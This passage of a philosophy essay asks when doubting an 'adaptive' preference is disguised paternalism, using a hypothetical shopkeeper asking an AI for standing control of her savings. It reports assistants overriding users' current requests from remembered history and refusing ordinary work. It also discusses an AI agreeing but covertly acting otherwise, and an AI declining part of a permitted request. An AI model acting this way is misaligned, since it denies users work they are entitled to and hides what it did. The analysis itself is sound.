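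The examples show that endorsement can't prove a preference autonomous, but it doesn't prove the opposite either. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 50% chance that Ines has adapted. He expects people who have adapted to endorse their preferences 90% of the time, and others to do so 75% of the time. If she endorses hers, he should raise the probability that she has adapted to about 55%. If she hesitates, he should instead lower it to about 29%, because hesitation is more common among people who have not adapted (25% against 10%). If he treats both endorsement and hesitation as signs that she has adapted, he is no longer using her answers as evidence, because evidence for adaptation in one answer requires evidence against it in the other.

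He can avoid this by relying on evidence other than her approval, such as when her wants changed, and by saying beforehand what would satisfy him. If she meets those conditions, he should drop the doubt rather than look for a deeper one.

Enoch's criterion is less vulnerable to this objection than it may seem, because it depends mostly on what other people did. Ines can't remove the doubt about her preference by insisting that she is happy, but the company's records might show that nobody deceived her. Such evidence will often be hard to get. Enoch adds that it can be hard to tell an adapted preference from a sensible choice among bad options. He thinks this uncertainty sometimes counts against interfering, but that leaving people alone is not always the safer choice.

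### Whether suspicion demeans her

According to Begon, some critics of the capability approach object that it treats oppressed people as irrational and "defective agents" when it sets aside what they say they want. Enoch denies that calling a preference less than fully autonomous insults the person who holds it. He says the fault lies in her situation, or in whoever put her there, and that nothing follows about her agency or moral responsibility. He adds that philosophers looking for true answers are not proclaiming anything about anyone, and that what to say in public is a separate matter. This defence is less useful to an accountant who has to reply to Ines than to a philosopher.

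One of Pettigrew's examples helps show when the reply would be demeaning. A lesbian living in Britain in 2012 has come to prefer staying unmarried because she can't marry the person she loves. After the law changes in 2014, a friend could reasonably ask whether she has thought about it again. But if she says she still doesn't want to marry, it would be insulting for the friend to treat her answer as a symptom of the old law while accepting the same answer from her straight brother, who has never liked weddings. Asking her need not be demeaning, but it is demeaning to demand better reasons from her than from other people before believing her.

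An adviser who avoids hard paternalism may still violate a person's self-determination by acting on his doubts. Arneson describes a man who impulsively decides to race his car on a foggy road. His choice may not be voluntary enough for Feinberg, but he wants to be the sort of person who acts on impulse, and he would resent being stopped. Arneson also points out that Feinberg compares a person's sovereignty to a nation's, and nobody thinks the United States could send troops into Mexico merely because Mexican policy rested on demonstrable errors. Someone who takes the comparison seriously might therefore reject soft paternalism as well. Arneson doesn't take this position, but he thinks Feinberg dismisses it too quickly.

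Enoch thinks we can sometimes respect people by refusing to go along with preferences that their oppressors caused them to have. That may be true for a friend who has known Ines for twenty years, but it is less convincing for an adviser who met her last month.

Never doubting anyone's preferences also does harm, and Arneson argues that the harm falls unequally. Paternalism may greatly benefit people who choose badly, who tend to be worse off already, but it offers little to people who choose well. He therefore suspects that opposition to paternalism is "an ideology of the good choosers". Ines has become a worse chooser of investments because she can no longer tell a good fund from a bad one. Arneson's point supports open hard paternalism, so a critic who claims to be respecting her choice cannot rely on it. But it also supports giving people clear explanations, which would help the worst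 choosers most without overriding anyone.

### Discounting, questioning and overriding

Someone who doubts a preference may discount it, question it, or override it. Discounting it means giving it less weight than usual, as evidence or in a decision. Questioning it means asking the person about it or giving her information. Overriding it means acting to prevent what she has chosen. The charge of hard paternalism gets much of its force from treating discounting and questioning as if they were overriding.

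Discounting a preference can be right for one purpose and wrong for another. Pettigrew lists three separate puzzles about adaptive preferences: whether satisfying them makes a person better off, whether to count them when a group makes a decision, and whether they have the usual protection against interference. He leaves open whether the same answer applies to all three. Suppose a town council asks shopkeepers whether to pay for bookkeeping classes. It might give less weight to those who began calling the skill worthless only when they lost it, but that would not give the council any authority over Ines's arrangement with her AI.

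*The Duty Against Paternalism* rejects many writers' assumption that a sufficiently defective choice needs no protection. It makes freedom, rather than autonomy, the liberal ideal. Children and animals can be free even if they can't be autonomous, and their freedom is worth protecting too. On this view, respecting someone's freedom means respecting even her defective choices and intervening only with her consent. This is stricter than Feinberg's view, and it has to explain whether others may stop the man who is unknowingly about to sprinkle arsenic on his eggs. The case against stopping Ines doesn't depend on so strict a view. Even if her preference is defective, someone would still have to show that the defect, like the man's ignorance, permits others to stop her.

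### An Elster-style test

The accounts of adaptive preference give different results for Ines, Bruno and Carla, the shopkeeper who always hated bookkeeping. Suppose Carla wants the same arrangement as Ines, and that she has wronged nobody and nobody has wronged her.

| Shopkeeper | Elster's process, if critics apply it evenly | Nussbaum's list, for choosing political principles | Enoch's criterion |
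|---|---|---|---|
| Ines adapted and wants to give up control | Doubt | Doubt, if she would lose a central capability | Doubt only if a wrong to her shaped the preference |
| Bruno adapted and wants to keep control | Doubt | No doubt | Doubt only if a wrong to him shaped the preference |
| Carla did not adapt and wants to give up control | No doubt | Unclear | No doubt |

On Elster's account, the results depend on how each preference arose, so a critic who uses it need not doubt only the preferences he dislikes, contrary to step 3. But he must test Bruno's preference as well as Ines's, and both people must be able to pass with reasonable effort. If Ines could pass only by relearning bookkeeping and then choosing not to do any, she would spend months on work she was trying to avoid. The critic could instead tell her the suspected explanation for her preference and ask whether she still wants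 the arrangement, which would take an afternoon.

An Elster-style test also has the advantage of using Ines's own standards. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes paternalists who judge a person mistaken by a standard within her own outlook from those who use a standard wholly outside it. But her outlook may include her "true" or "ideal" self, so internal paternalism can still involve the impersonation that Berlin condemned.

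Arneson discusses how some young people start smoking because it fits the image they want to have, knowing that older people often regret it. He says that a soft paternalist can't ban smoking to protect their future selves, because the decision belongs to the present self. By the same reasoning, a soft paternalist can't stop Ines merely because she would care more about being in charge if she had her skill back. But Arneson also notes that a false belief can keep a basic desire alive, and that on Feinberg's view others may then restrain the person until they can correct the belief. So if regaining her skill would let Ines see that the AI's accounts are poor, someone may tell her so now and make sure she has understood before she signs.

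Failing the test would not make Ines's choice involuntary either. Enoch thinks adapting is usually irrational in some way, but that this implies nothing about autonomy. Treating an adaptive preference as not voluntary enough (step 2) is therefore a mistake on Elster's account. A critic may use the test to decide what to ask Ines, but if he overrules her because she fails it, the charge of disguised hard paternalism is correct.

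### Nussbaum's open view of the good

Nussbaum would agree with much of the charge against her. She uses her list of capabilities to decide which adaptations matter, which is why, in the table, she has no reason to doubt Bruno's preference. But she doesn't disguise the view of the good behind her list, because she says openly that the list rests on one.

Whether Nussbaum's approach is hard paternalism depends on how people use her list of capabilities. Like Nussbaum, most capability theorists would not force anyone to use a capability. They treat preferences mainly as evidence of which capabilities everyone should have. Begon gives the example of a celibate monk who still thinks it important that people have the opportunity for sex. His celibacy is no objection to listing that opportunity. The view of someone who thought the opportunity unimportant, and believed he was flourishing without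 it, would be evidence against listing it. Similarly, Ines might say that people should be able to find out how their money is doing, but that she would rather not bother. Her request would then be consistent with Nussbaum's list.

The worry is greater when someone does disagree with the list. Begon sees a danger of circularity, because theorists draw up the list by consulting people with reliable preferences, and on Nussbaum's approach a preference is reliable only if it fits the list. The approach might then apply only to people who already accept it. Nussbaum can reply that she also looks at what people want once they have tried both ways of living. Still, the circularity is a reason to be cautious about using the list against a particular person, because it may wrongly exclude them.

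Some policies based on the list do not restrict private choice. A government could require AI companies to offer every customer a plain explanation of her finances, which Ines could delete unread. A ban on standing authority would take an option away from her. If the ban were mainly meant to protect people who understood the arrangement and still wanted it, it would be hard paternalism as Pope defines it, because it would restrict substantially voluntary conduct for their own sake. If it were meant to protect the many who wrongly thought they could cancel with a click, the government could defend it as soft paternalism, and the loss to Ines would be a side effect. As Arneson says, laws have to be coarse to be workable. But the government should then show that such mistakes are common and that a warning would not correct them.

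The accountant has no such defence, because he isn't choosing principles for a country and he knows that Ines has made no mistake. If he refuses because control over one's property is a central capability, he is using a political principle to supervise a private choice, and his refusal is hard paternalism.

### Enoch and the refusal to profit

Enoch doubts a preference when it came from an injustice, even if he approves of the preference itself. His criterion does need a moral view, but about what other people owed Ines rather than how she should live. So the charge of hard paternalism misdescribes his position. Enoch accepts that people who disagree about justice will also disagree about which preferences to doubt.

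His "dangerous conclusion", as he calls it, strengthens the charge of hard paternalism. If injustice has shaped a person's preference, the usual reason for leaving her alone, that she is living by her own commitments, becomes weaker or disappears. That alone is no reason to interfere, so anyone who interferes needs another, and the obvious one is that Ines would be better off. The injustice would then only remove an objection to interfering, and the reason to interfere would come from the interferer's view of her good. If she was competent, informed and under no pressure when she chose, Feinberg would call this hard paternalism, whatever had happened to her earlier.

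The criterion is safer as a reason for declining to benefit. Suppose again that the company hid its findings about lost skills and would now earn a higher fee if she gave it standing authority. It can refuse to sell her the arrangement because it does not want to profit from its own deception. That reason would apply even if the arrangement were excellent for her. This goes a little beyond Enoch's own criterion. One test of the company's sincerity is whether it would mind if she got the same arrangement from a rival that had done nothing wrong. If it would try to prevent that for her sake, it is protecting her from her own choice.

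But a refusal can have the effect of a ban if nobody else offers the service. Ines may then care little that the company's motive isn't paternalistic.

### When the charge succeeds

The charge of hard paternalism is correct when someone prevents a competent, informed and unforced choice because he thinks the person would be better off choosing differently, and defends this by calling her preference adaptive. The accountant at the start fits this description if he blocks the arrangement to protect Ines. That is more likely to be his reason if he would also stop Carla, sees nothing to ask Bruno about, or can't describe any answer from Ines that would satisfy him.

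The charge of hard paternalism doesn't apply to someone who asks Ines about her reasons, tells her something she didn't know, or gives her preference less weight in a decision about other people. It also doesn't apply to someone who refuses to take part for a reason unrelated to her good. The accountant might refuse because he doesn't want to be liable for transactions that nobody reviews. That would be an ordinary business decision, as long as it was his real reason and he didn't stop her from going elsewhere.

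The charge of disguised hard paternalism also does not refute a hard paternalist who openly admits that Ines's choice is voluntary and argues that ruin in old age would be bad enough to justify stopping her. He needs an argument like Arneson's, and he has to show that the danger is real and that nothing milder would work. This would be difficult in Ines's case, because an annual check by an outsider might remove most of the danger, and he could suggest that first.

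Delay is the most difficult case. A soft paternalist may delay a choice while finding out whether it is voluntary, so a week's wait and a conversation about the funds would be easy to defend. Suppose Ines answers every question and the accountant asks for another week, and then another. Each delay looks like an inquiry, but after the third or fourth she still doesn't have what she asked for, and he has learned nothing new. To keep the delay from becoming a refusal, he should tell her at the start what he wants to find out and on what date he will accept her answer.

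## What an AI may do when it doubts a request to hand over control

The accountant had no part in making Ines dependent on an AI, but when she makes her request to the AI itself, she is asking the system whose help caused her to lose the skill. The company behind it may earn a higher fee if the AI agrees. The AI's information about her comes mainly from bank records and monthly approvals, so it may not include her plan to sell the shop next spring or the fact that her sister is an auditor.

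The AI helped cause Ines's dependence, which gives it a reason to explain what she has lost and help her get it back, but no special authority to decide for her. The fee is a reason to distrust any argument it produces for saying yes, though refusing can also serve the company's financial interests if it fears lawsuits over transactions that nobody reviewed. Because the AI sees so little of her life, it should ask before it draws conclusions. But it has better evidence than anyone about how she reviews the summaries. Its logs might show that she used to spend ten minutes on each one and question several items, and that for the past year she has approved every one within seconds.

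An AI with records like these may let its understanding of a person from past conversations override her current instruction, although she never authorised that. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, calls this "relational schema lock-in" and collects public reports of it. In one, a user asked for one more image prompt and said it would be the last. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, called the requests procrastination and refused. In another, the assistant stopped work and told the user to type the data into a spreadsheet personally. These are selected complaints, so they don't show how common the behaviour is. But an AI that remembers how proud Ines once was of her books could make the same mistake by treating her old pride as her real instruction.

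### Whether declining interferes with her

No one is entitled to another person's services. If an accountant turns Ines down because he wants shorter hours, she loses nothing she had a right to. Paternalism requires interference, so a refusal that leaves her other options unchanged may not be paternalistic.

She could still object to the reason. Suppose one neighbour won't lend her a ladder because he needs it, and another won't because he thinks she would fall off. She goes without a ladder either way, but only the second neighbour has substituted his judgement of her safety for her own. She can complain that this is disrespectful, but that is a weaker complaint than one about being stopped.

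An AI is only partly comparable to a human adviser. The accountant may refuse work because he has a life and a business of his own. The AI has neither, so the right to refuse work presumably belongs to the company that provides it. If the company's contract with Ines included standing authority, refusing it would mean withholding something she had paid for. The two also differ in scale. An accountant's scruples affect his own clients, but the AI's policy works more like a regulation because it will give much the same answer to every shopkeeper who uses it.

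A refusal restricts Ines more when the AI is hard to replace. If a rival would need months to take over her records, telling her to go elsewhere is little help. Even so, if the AI declines the new role but keeps reconciling her statements and sending summaries, she is no worse off than she was last month. A company that wants to be free to refuse should therefore make it easy for her to leave, for instance by giving her the records in a form that other software can open.

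### A presumption that advice can answer

English law has long dealt with people who sign away property to someone they trust. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords decided eight appeals together, each involving a wife who had put up her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his company. Lord Nicholls, who gave the main judgment, explained that a court may infer undue influence if the person who signed shows that she placed trust and confidence in someone over her financial affairs, and that the transaction calls for explanation because the ordinary motives of people in such a relationship don't readily account for it. The other side must then produce evidence that she agreed of her own free will.

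A court needs more than a relationship of trust to suspect undue influence. It would be absurd to presume it whenever a patient gives her doctor a box of chocolates, but if she signs over her house, a court will want to know why. Evidence that she took independent advice often removes the suspicion, although Lord Nicholls warned that a person can fully understand a transaction and still be under someone's influence. The court can find undue influence without finding her incompetent or even foolish, and it will uphold a bad bargain if she made it freely.

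The judgment also describes what a solicitor should do before a wife signs. He should meet her without her husband, explain the documents and the risks in plain language, make clear that she has a choice, and ask whether she wants to go ahead. The decision is hers, so he should refuse to act only if it is obvious that someone is doing her a grave wrong.

Ines certainly trusts the AI with her finances, and ordinary motives explain why busy people let an AI pay their bills and even invest their money. Those motives don't explain as well why she would accept terms that make leaving slow and expensive, since the terms benefit the company and seem to do nothing for her. If she still wants the arrangement after an hour with an accountant who earns the same whatever she decides, the presumption has probably been answered.

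This approach also avoids much of the problem of disguised paternalism. The doubt comes from the AI's position and the terms of the deal, so the AI doesn't need an opinion about whether people should run their own affairs. Carla, who kept her skills and always hated bookkeeping, would get the same hour of advice if she trusted the AI as much and asked for the same terms.

The legal model has limits, though. Courts apply it after an agreement is signed, when the person who signed wants to get out of it. Ines doesn't want to get out, and the doctrine gives no one the power to stop her from signing. The AI would also be applying the presumption to itself, whereas a judge is independent of both sides. The AI could send her to an adviser as a precaution, as banks do with wives who guarantee their husbands' debts, but it shouldn't then judge whether she gave the right answer.

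Advice also helps with some problems more than others. It can correct a mistake and give people a chance to speak away from whoever is pressing them, but it can't restore a skill in an hour. If Ines has stopped caring about being in charge, she may understand every word and remain indifferent, which is close to what Lord Nicholls warned about. A court can order the return of a house, but it has no way to restore three years of missed practice. A second AI from the same developer would hardly be an independent adviser, since it might share the first one's interests and errors.

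### From complying to declining

The AI should simply do most of what Ines asks. Her choice about the bookkeeping easily meets Feinberg's standard. The whole request also meets it if she has learned that the AI does better work than she ever did and the terms let her leave. In that case, neither Elster nor Feinberg would object.

If the AI has doubts about the investments, it can ask what she would want if she could still do the work as well as she did three years ago. This question applies the restoration test, and it addresses Elster's worry that losing options can change what people want. Her answer helps the AI see what else to offer, but it doesn't settle whether she may have the arrangement. If she says she would take the investments back at once, she may want readable summaries more than she wants standing authority. If she says she would still hand them over, the AI has learned something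 about her that it couldn't have learned from its logs. It should ask neutrally and only once, because asking every month would put pressure on her.

The AI can also tell Ines what she has stopped doing. Suppose she questioned 31 items in her first year, four in her second and none in her third, and that two of the four were real errors. Ines knows that she has lost the skill, but she may not know how fast she lost it or that her checking used to catch errors. Feinberg's concern with ignorance justifies telling her this, and Colburn's idea of covert influence justifies telling her why the AI suspects that her wants have changed. The AI should also mention the higher fee and the nearby accountants who take small clients. On Olsaretti's account, learning about those accountants could turn a forced choice into a voluntary one if Ines had wrongly thought she had nowhere else to go.

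The AI shouldn't argue for its own picks and call that information. Research cited in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* found that explanations can make people more likely to follow an AI's recommendations without making the joint decisions more accurate. Someone who can't judge funds will find it hard to resist a fluent argument for this one. Figures that her accountant could check would be more useful to her.

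Next, the AI could offer Ines the same help with review dates and a way to take back control. It would make every decision for a year without asking, send her one page of plain figures each quarter, and lose its authority on a fixed date unless she renewed it. Mill's reasoning supports this because each renewal is new evidence that the arrangement suits her. Nussbaum's does too, because Ines can still find out how her plans are going and respond. With the earlier figures, if leaving added only 1 rather than 4 to the burden of relearning, she would break even after six years instead of nine.

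A yearly renewal could become as much a formality as the monthly approval. A short report from an accountant before each renewal would give Ines a basis for her decision. Buijsman and colleagues also recommend "defeater mechanisms", which give users a reason to doubt an output when the system may be failing. For Ines, this might be a note on the quarterly page that the AI has bought a kind of fund it has never handled before.

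The AI could also offer Ines practice to rebuild the skill. Nussbaum's theory supports the offer if Ines has lost part of a central capability, and Enoch's supports it if the company wronged her, in which case the company should pay. Offers of practice or review dates don't restrict her as long as she can turn them down. If the AI will take on the investments only with review dates, it is declining part of her request.

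The AI has a fairly good case for declining the part that is hard to undo. Ines trusts this AI because she has used it for three years, but the company will replace the underlying model, perhaps several times, and her authority would pass to systems that nobody has yet tried. Feinberg's standard is high when someone stakes her savings on terms she can't easily escape, and here even a careful person lacks the facts. AI agents also make odd mistakes with money. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* mentions one that ran a small store for a month, invented payment details, priced goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts.

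She also loses little if the AI declines that part, because she wants to stop approving summaries and can do so without giving up the power to leave. If she did want the arrangement to be hard to undo, as a precaution against her own panic, the AI could agree to wait 30 days before acting on a cancellation. If she understood all this and still insisted on permanent terms, refusing for her own good would be hard paternalism, though of a mild kind. The company could more easily defend a refusal if it granted such powers to nobody, because it didn't trust its future systems with them.

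The AI would need a stronger reason to refuse altogether. Feinberg would allow a temporary refusal if Ines had a serious false belief that explanation hadn't yet corrected, or if her messages suggested that someone else was dictating them. Neither is true of Ines as described. An AI that refused her anyway would have to make an openly paternalistic argument and explain why review dates weren't enough.

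The AI could also say yes and then quietly do something else, which is worse than any open refusal. Yang tested something similar with 360 participants. When the assistant openly resisted, fewer people completed the task, but what they sent matched what they had asked for. When the assistant wrote a letter suspending an arrangement, 75% sent it, including 11 people who could read the letter and said their final intention was to cancel. If the AI accepted standing authority over Ines's savings but kept a third in cash because it expected her to regret the risk, she would have almost no chance of noticing.

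### Keeping the skill, and what it costs

Offering people practice is worthwhile only if practice works, and there is little evidence that it does. One idea is to have people think before they consult the AI. *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?*, a *TIME* article (Pillay, 2026), describes a study by University of Chicago and University of Toronto researchers in which people analysed documents and wrote a critical argument. Participants who had enough time did worse if they used AI early. They tended to remember less, narrow their thinking too soon and stick to the AI's first framing of the issue. Those who used it late, after working through the problem themselves, engaged more deeply with opposing views. But when time was short, having AI from the start improved performance.

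Thinking first takes time, and for someone in a hurry it can also lower the quality of the work. Ines first used the AI in a busy season, when this advice would have been hardest to follow. The study also measured the quality of the work but not whether people could do it alone a month later, so thinking first might well improve an essay without improving the writer's skill.

Designers can build the pause into the software. "Cognitive forcing functions" make people examine the AI's advice before accepting it, for example by having them commit to their own answer first. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites earlier research in which such features reduced overreliance but made the system less convenient or less satisfying. That is a problem for a company that competes on convenience, and it means the customers who most need the feature may be the first to switch it off.

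Help that improves people's work does not necessarily teach them to do it themselves. In a study that Buijsman and colleagues describe, students reviewed each other's work with an AI tool that prompted them to improve their comments. They made concrete and relevant suggestions with the tool, but their comments became shorter and more generic when the researchers took it away. Buijsman and colleagues add that this may not be deskilling, since the study didn't look at long-term effects.

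The extra time may sometimes be small. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who asked the AI only conceptual questions took about two minutes longer than those who left all the coding to it, though the result might differ if everyone were assigned to work that way.

Regular practice without AI may not be enough to preserve a skill. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors' unaided detection rate fell even though they still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. If the AI caused that fall, this much practice did not prevent it. Perhaps unaided work preserves a skill only when people get feedback on what they missed, which a doctor who overlooks a growth usually doesn't.

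The psychologist Sam Gilbert is sceptical that AI will cause widespread deskilling. He told Pillay that technology changes people's incentive to use an ability more than the ability itself. Maps gave people less reason to memorise routes, but people can still memorise them. If that is right, Ines could put off practising until she needed to. Gilbert's view seems more plausible for general abilities such as memory than for knowing which expenses a shop may deduct. Zana Buçinca, who studies how people work with AI, raises a problem closer to Ines's. Plans for people to supervise AI depend on those people having the expertise to tell when it is wrong, which they acquire by doing the work.

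Ines would benefit most from practice in judging accounts rather than producing them. Once a month, the AI could show her an old summary containing a known error and let her look for it before revealing the answer. Her mistakes would do no harm, and she would find out at once what she had missed. Twenty minutes a month comes to four hours a year, and none of these studies tests whether that is enough. The AI should tell her this, so that she doesn't mistake the exercise for proof that she can supervise the AI.

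### What developers have published

Two developers have published descriptions of how they want their models to behave, and both discuss this problem. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026) asks Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions within her own life, and to care about her long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. Claude should not encourage reliance on itself that isn't in the person's genuine interest. Anthropic accepts reliance that the person "would endorse on reflection". For example, a programmer who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if she has said she wants to improve her abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that relying on Claude is bad for her.

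Ines has never said that she wants to get better at bookkeeping, so the code example supports granting her request. It is harder to say whether Claude could infer that her dependence is bad for her. If Claude needs evidence from Ines's own aims, such as her wish to retire at sixty, the rule fits soft paternalism. If a general belief that people should manage their own money were enough, the rule would rest on the kind of view about what is good for people that critics of adaptive preferences often disguise.

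Anthropic also has rules for businesses that build on Claude. Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal* reports that when Claude makes recommendations affecting someone's health or finances, a qualified human must be able to review them, and the person affected must know that an AI was involved. If a company ran Ines's service on Claude and nobody could review the investment advice, the company would seem to be breaking this rule. The reviewer need not be Ines. An accountant who checks the advice once a year might be enough, and that is roughly what she would want.

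OpenAI revised its *Model Spec*, the equivalent document for its GPT models, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces that the company has reorganised it around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had already promised that the company would not allow its models to be used "for undermining human autonomy", and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that commitments of this kind are unchanged.

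Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to Ines. A model should consider how users might respond to facts they have overlooked or to more time to think, and it may raise these with them. For example, someone about to send an angry email might regret it. But the model must not treat its forecast of what a user would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". This is close to Berlin's objection to monstrous impersonation. It would allow the AI to ask Ines the restoration question, but not to act on the answer it expected her to give.

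In other examples, OpenAI wants the AI to intervene only lightly. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has asked ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse and then asks for a chocolate cake. ChatGPT should ask him one question and place the order if he confirms. Ines has never asked anyone to restrain her, so she deserves at least as much deference, although her decision is much harder to reverse than a cake order. OpenAI also expects models to work under standing permissions with limits. Before booking a business trip, a model should propose a budget and a deadline, and it may not exceed them even if that would serve the user. Ines could give the AI authority over her savings in the same way, with a cap on how much it may move in a month before it has to ask.

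Models don't always follow their developers' published rules. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models don't yet fully reflect the new document. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' published rules, using the developers' own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. That figure is only a rough guide, because the test predates both current documents and a model may judge models from its own family too leniently.

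### Endorsement after the fact

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. The angry email illustrates this, because the writer will have calmed down by tomorrow and nearly everyone trusts what a person decides when calm over what they decide when furious. Waiting makes Ines's case harder, because the longer the AI waits before asking her to reflect, the more her reliance will have shaped the values she reflects with.

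Anthropic's standard is therefore incomplete until someone specifies when the reflection takes place. The Ines who has stopped caring about being in charge endorses her reliance if she reflects today, and would probably endorse it more warmly after the AI had held standing authority for a year. But in her first month with the AI, when she could still do the books and enjoyed it, she might have been dismayed to hear how things would turn out. The answer can depend on the date, so people on either side can choose the date that suits them.

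None of these dates is obviously the right one. In her first month, Ines had not yet seen how good the AI was or how pleasant free evenings are. She now knows both, but may no longer feel the force of what she gave up. A reasonable compromise would have been for the AI to ask her at the start what she wanted to remain able to do for herself. She might have written that she always wanted to be able to tell whether her savings were on course. When she asks for standing authority three years later, the AI could show her the note and ask whether she still agrees with it.

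The AI should use Ines's old note only as a reminder. If it enforced the note against her wishes, it would make the error Yang describes, letting a past self overrule the present one. Yang makes an exception where the user has authorised the assistant to keep to a lasting rule, as the man with the sweets did, but even he gets the cake if he confirms that he wants it. So if Ines reads her note, thinks about it and says she has changed her mind, the AI should accept that.

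Enoch's distinction between the two kinds of autonomy suggests a limit on how Anthropic's standard should be used. What Ines would endorse on reflection is evidence about her deeper commitments, so it can guide which habits the AI encourages, which defaults the company sets and what the AI offers first. It can't replace her final decision about her own savings. Anthropic seems to intend something like this, since it pairs its rule about reliance with a separate instruction to respect people's decisions about their own lives.

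A company that wanted to know whether it met the standard would learn more from customers who had just spent an hour with an independent accountant, or had recently spent a month doing the work themselves, than from a general survey of its long-term customers. Most long-term customers would say they were glad to rely on the AI, whether it had served them well or they had merely stopped objecting.
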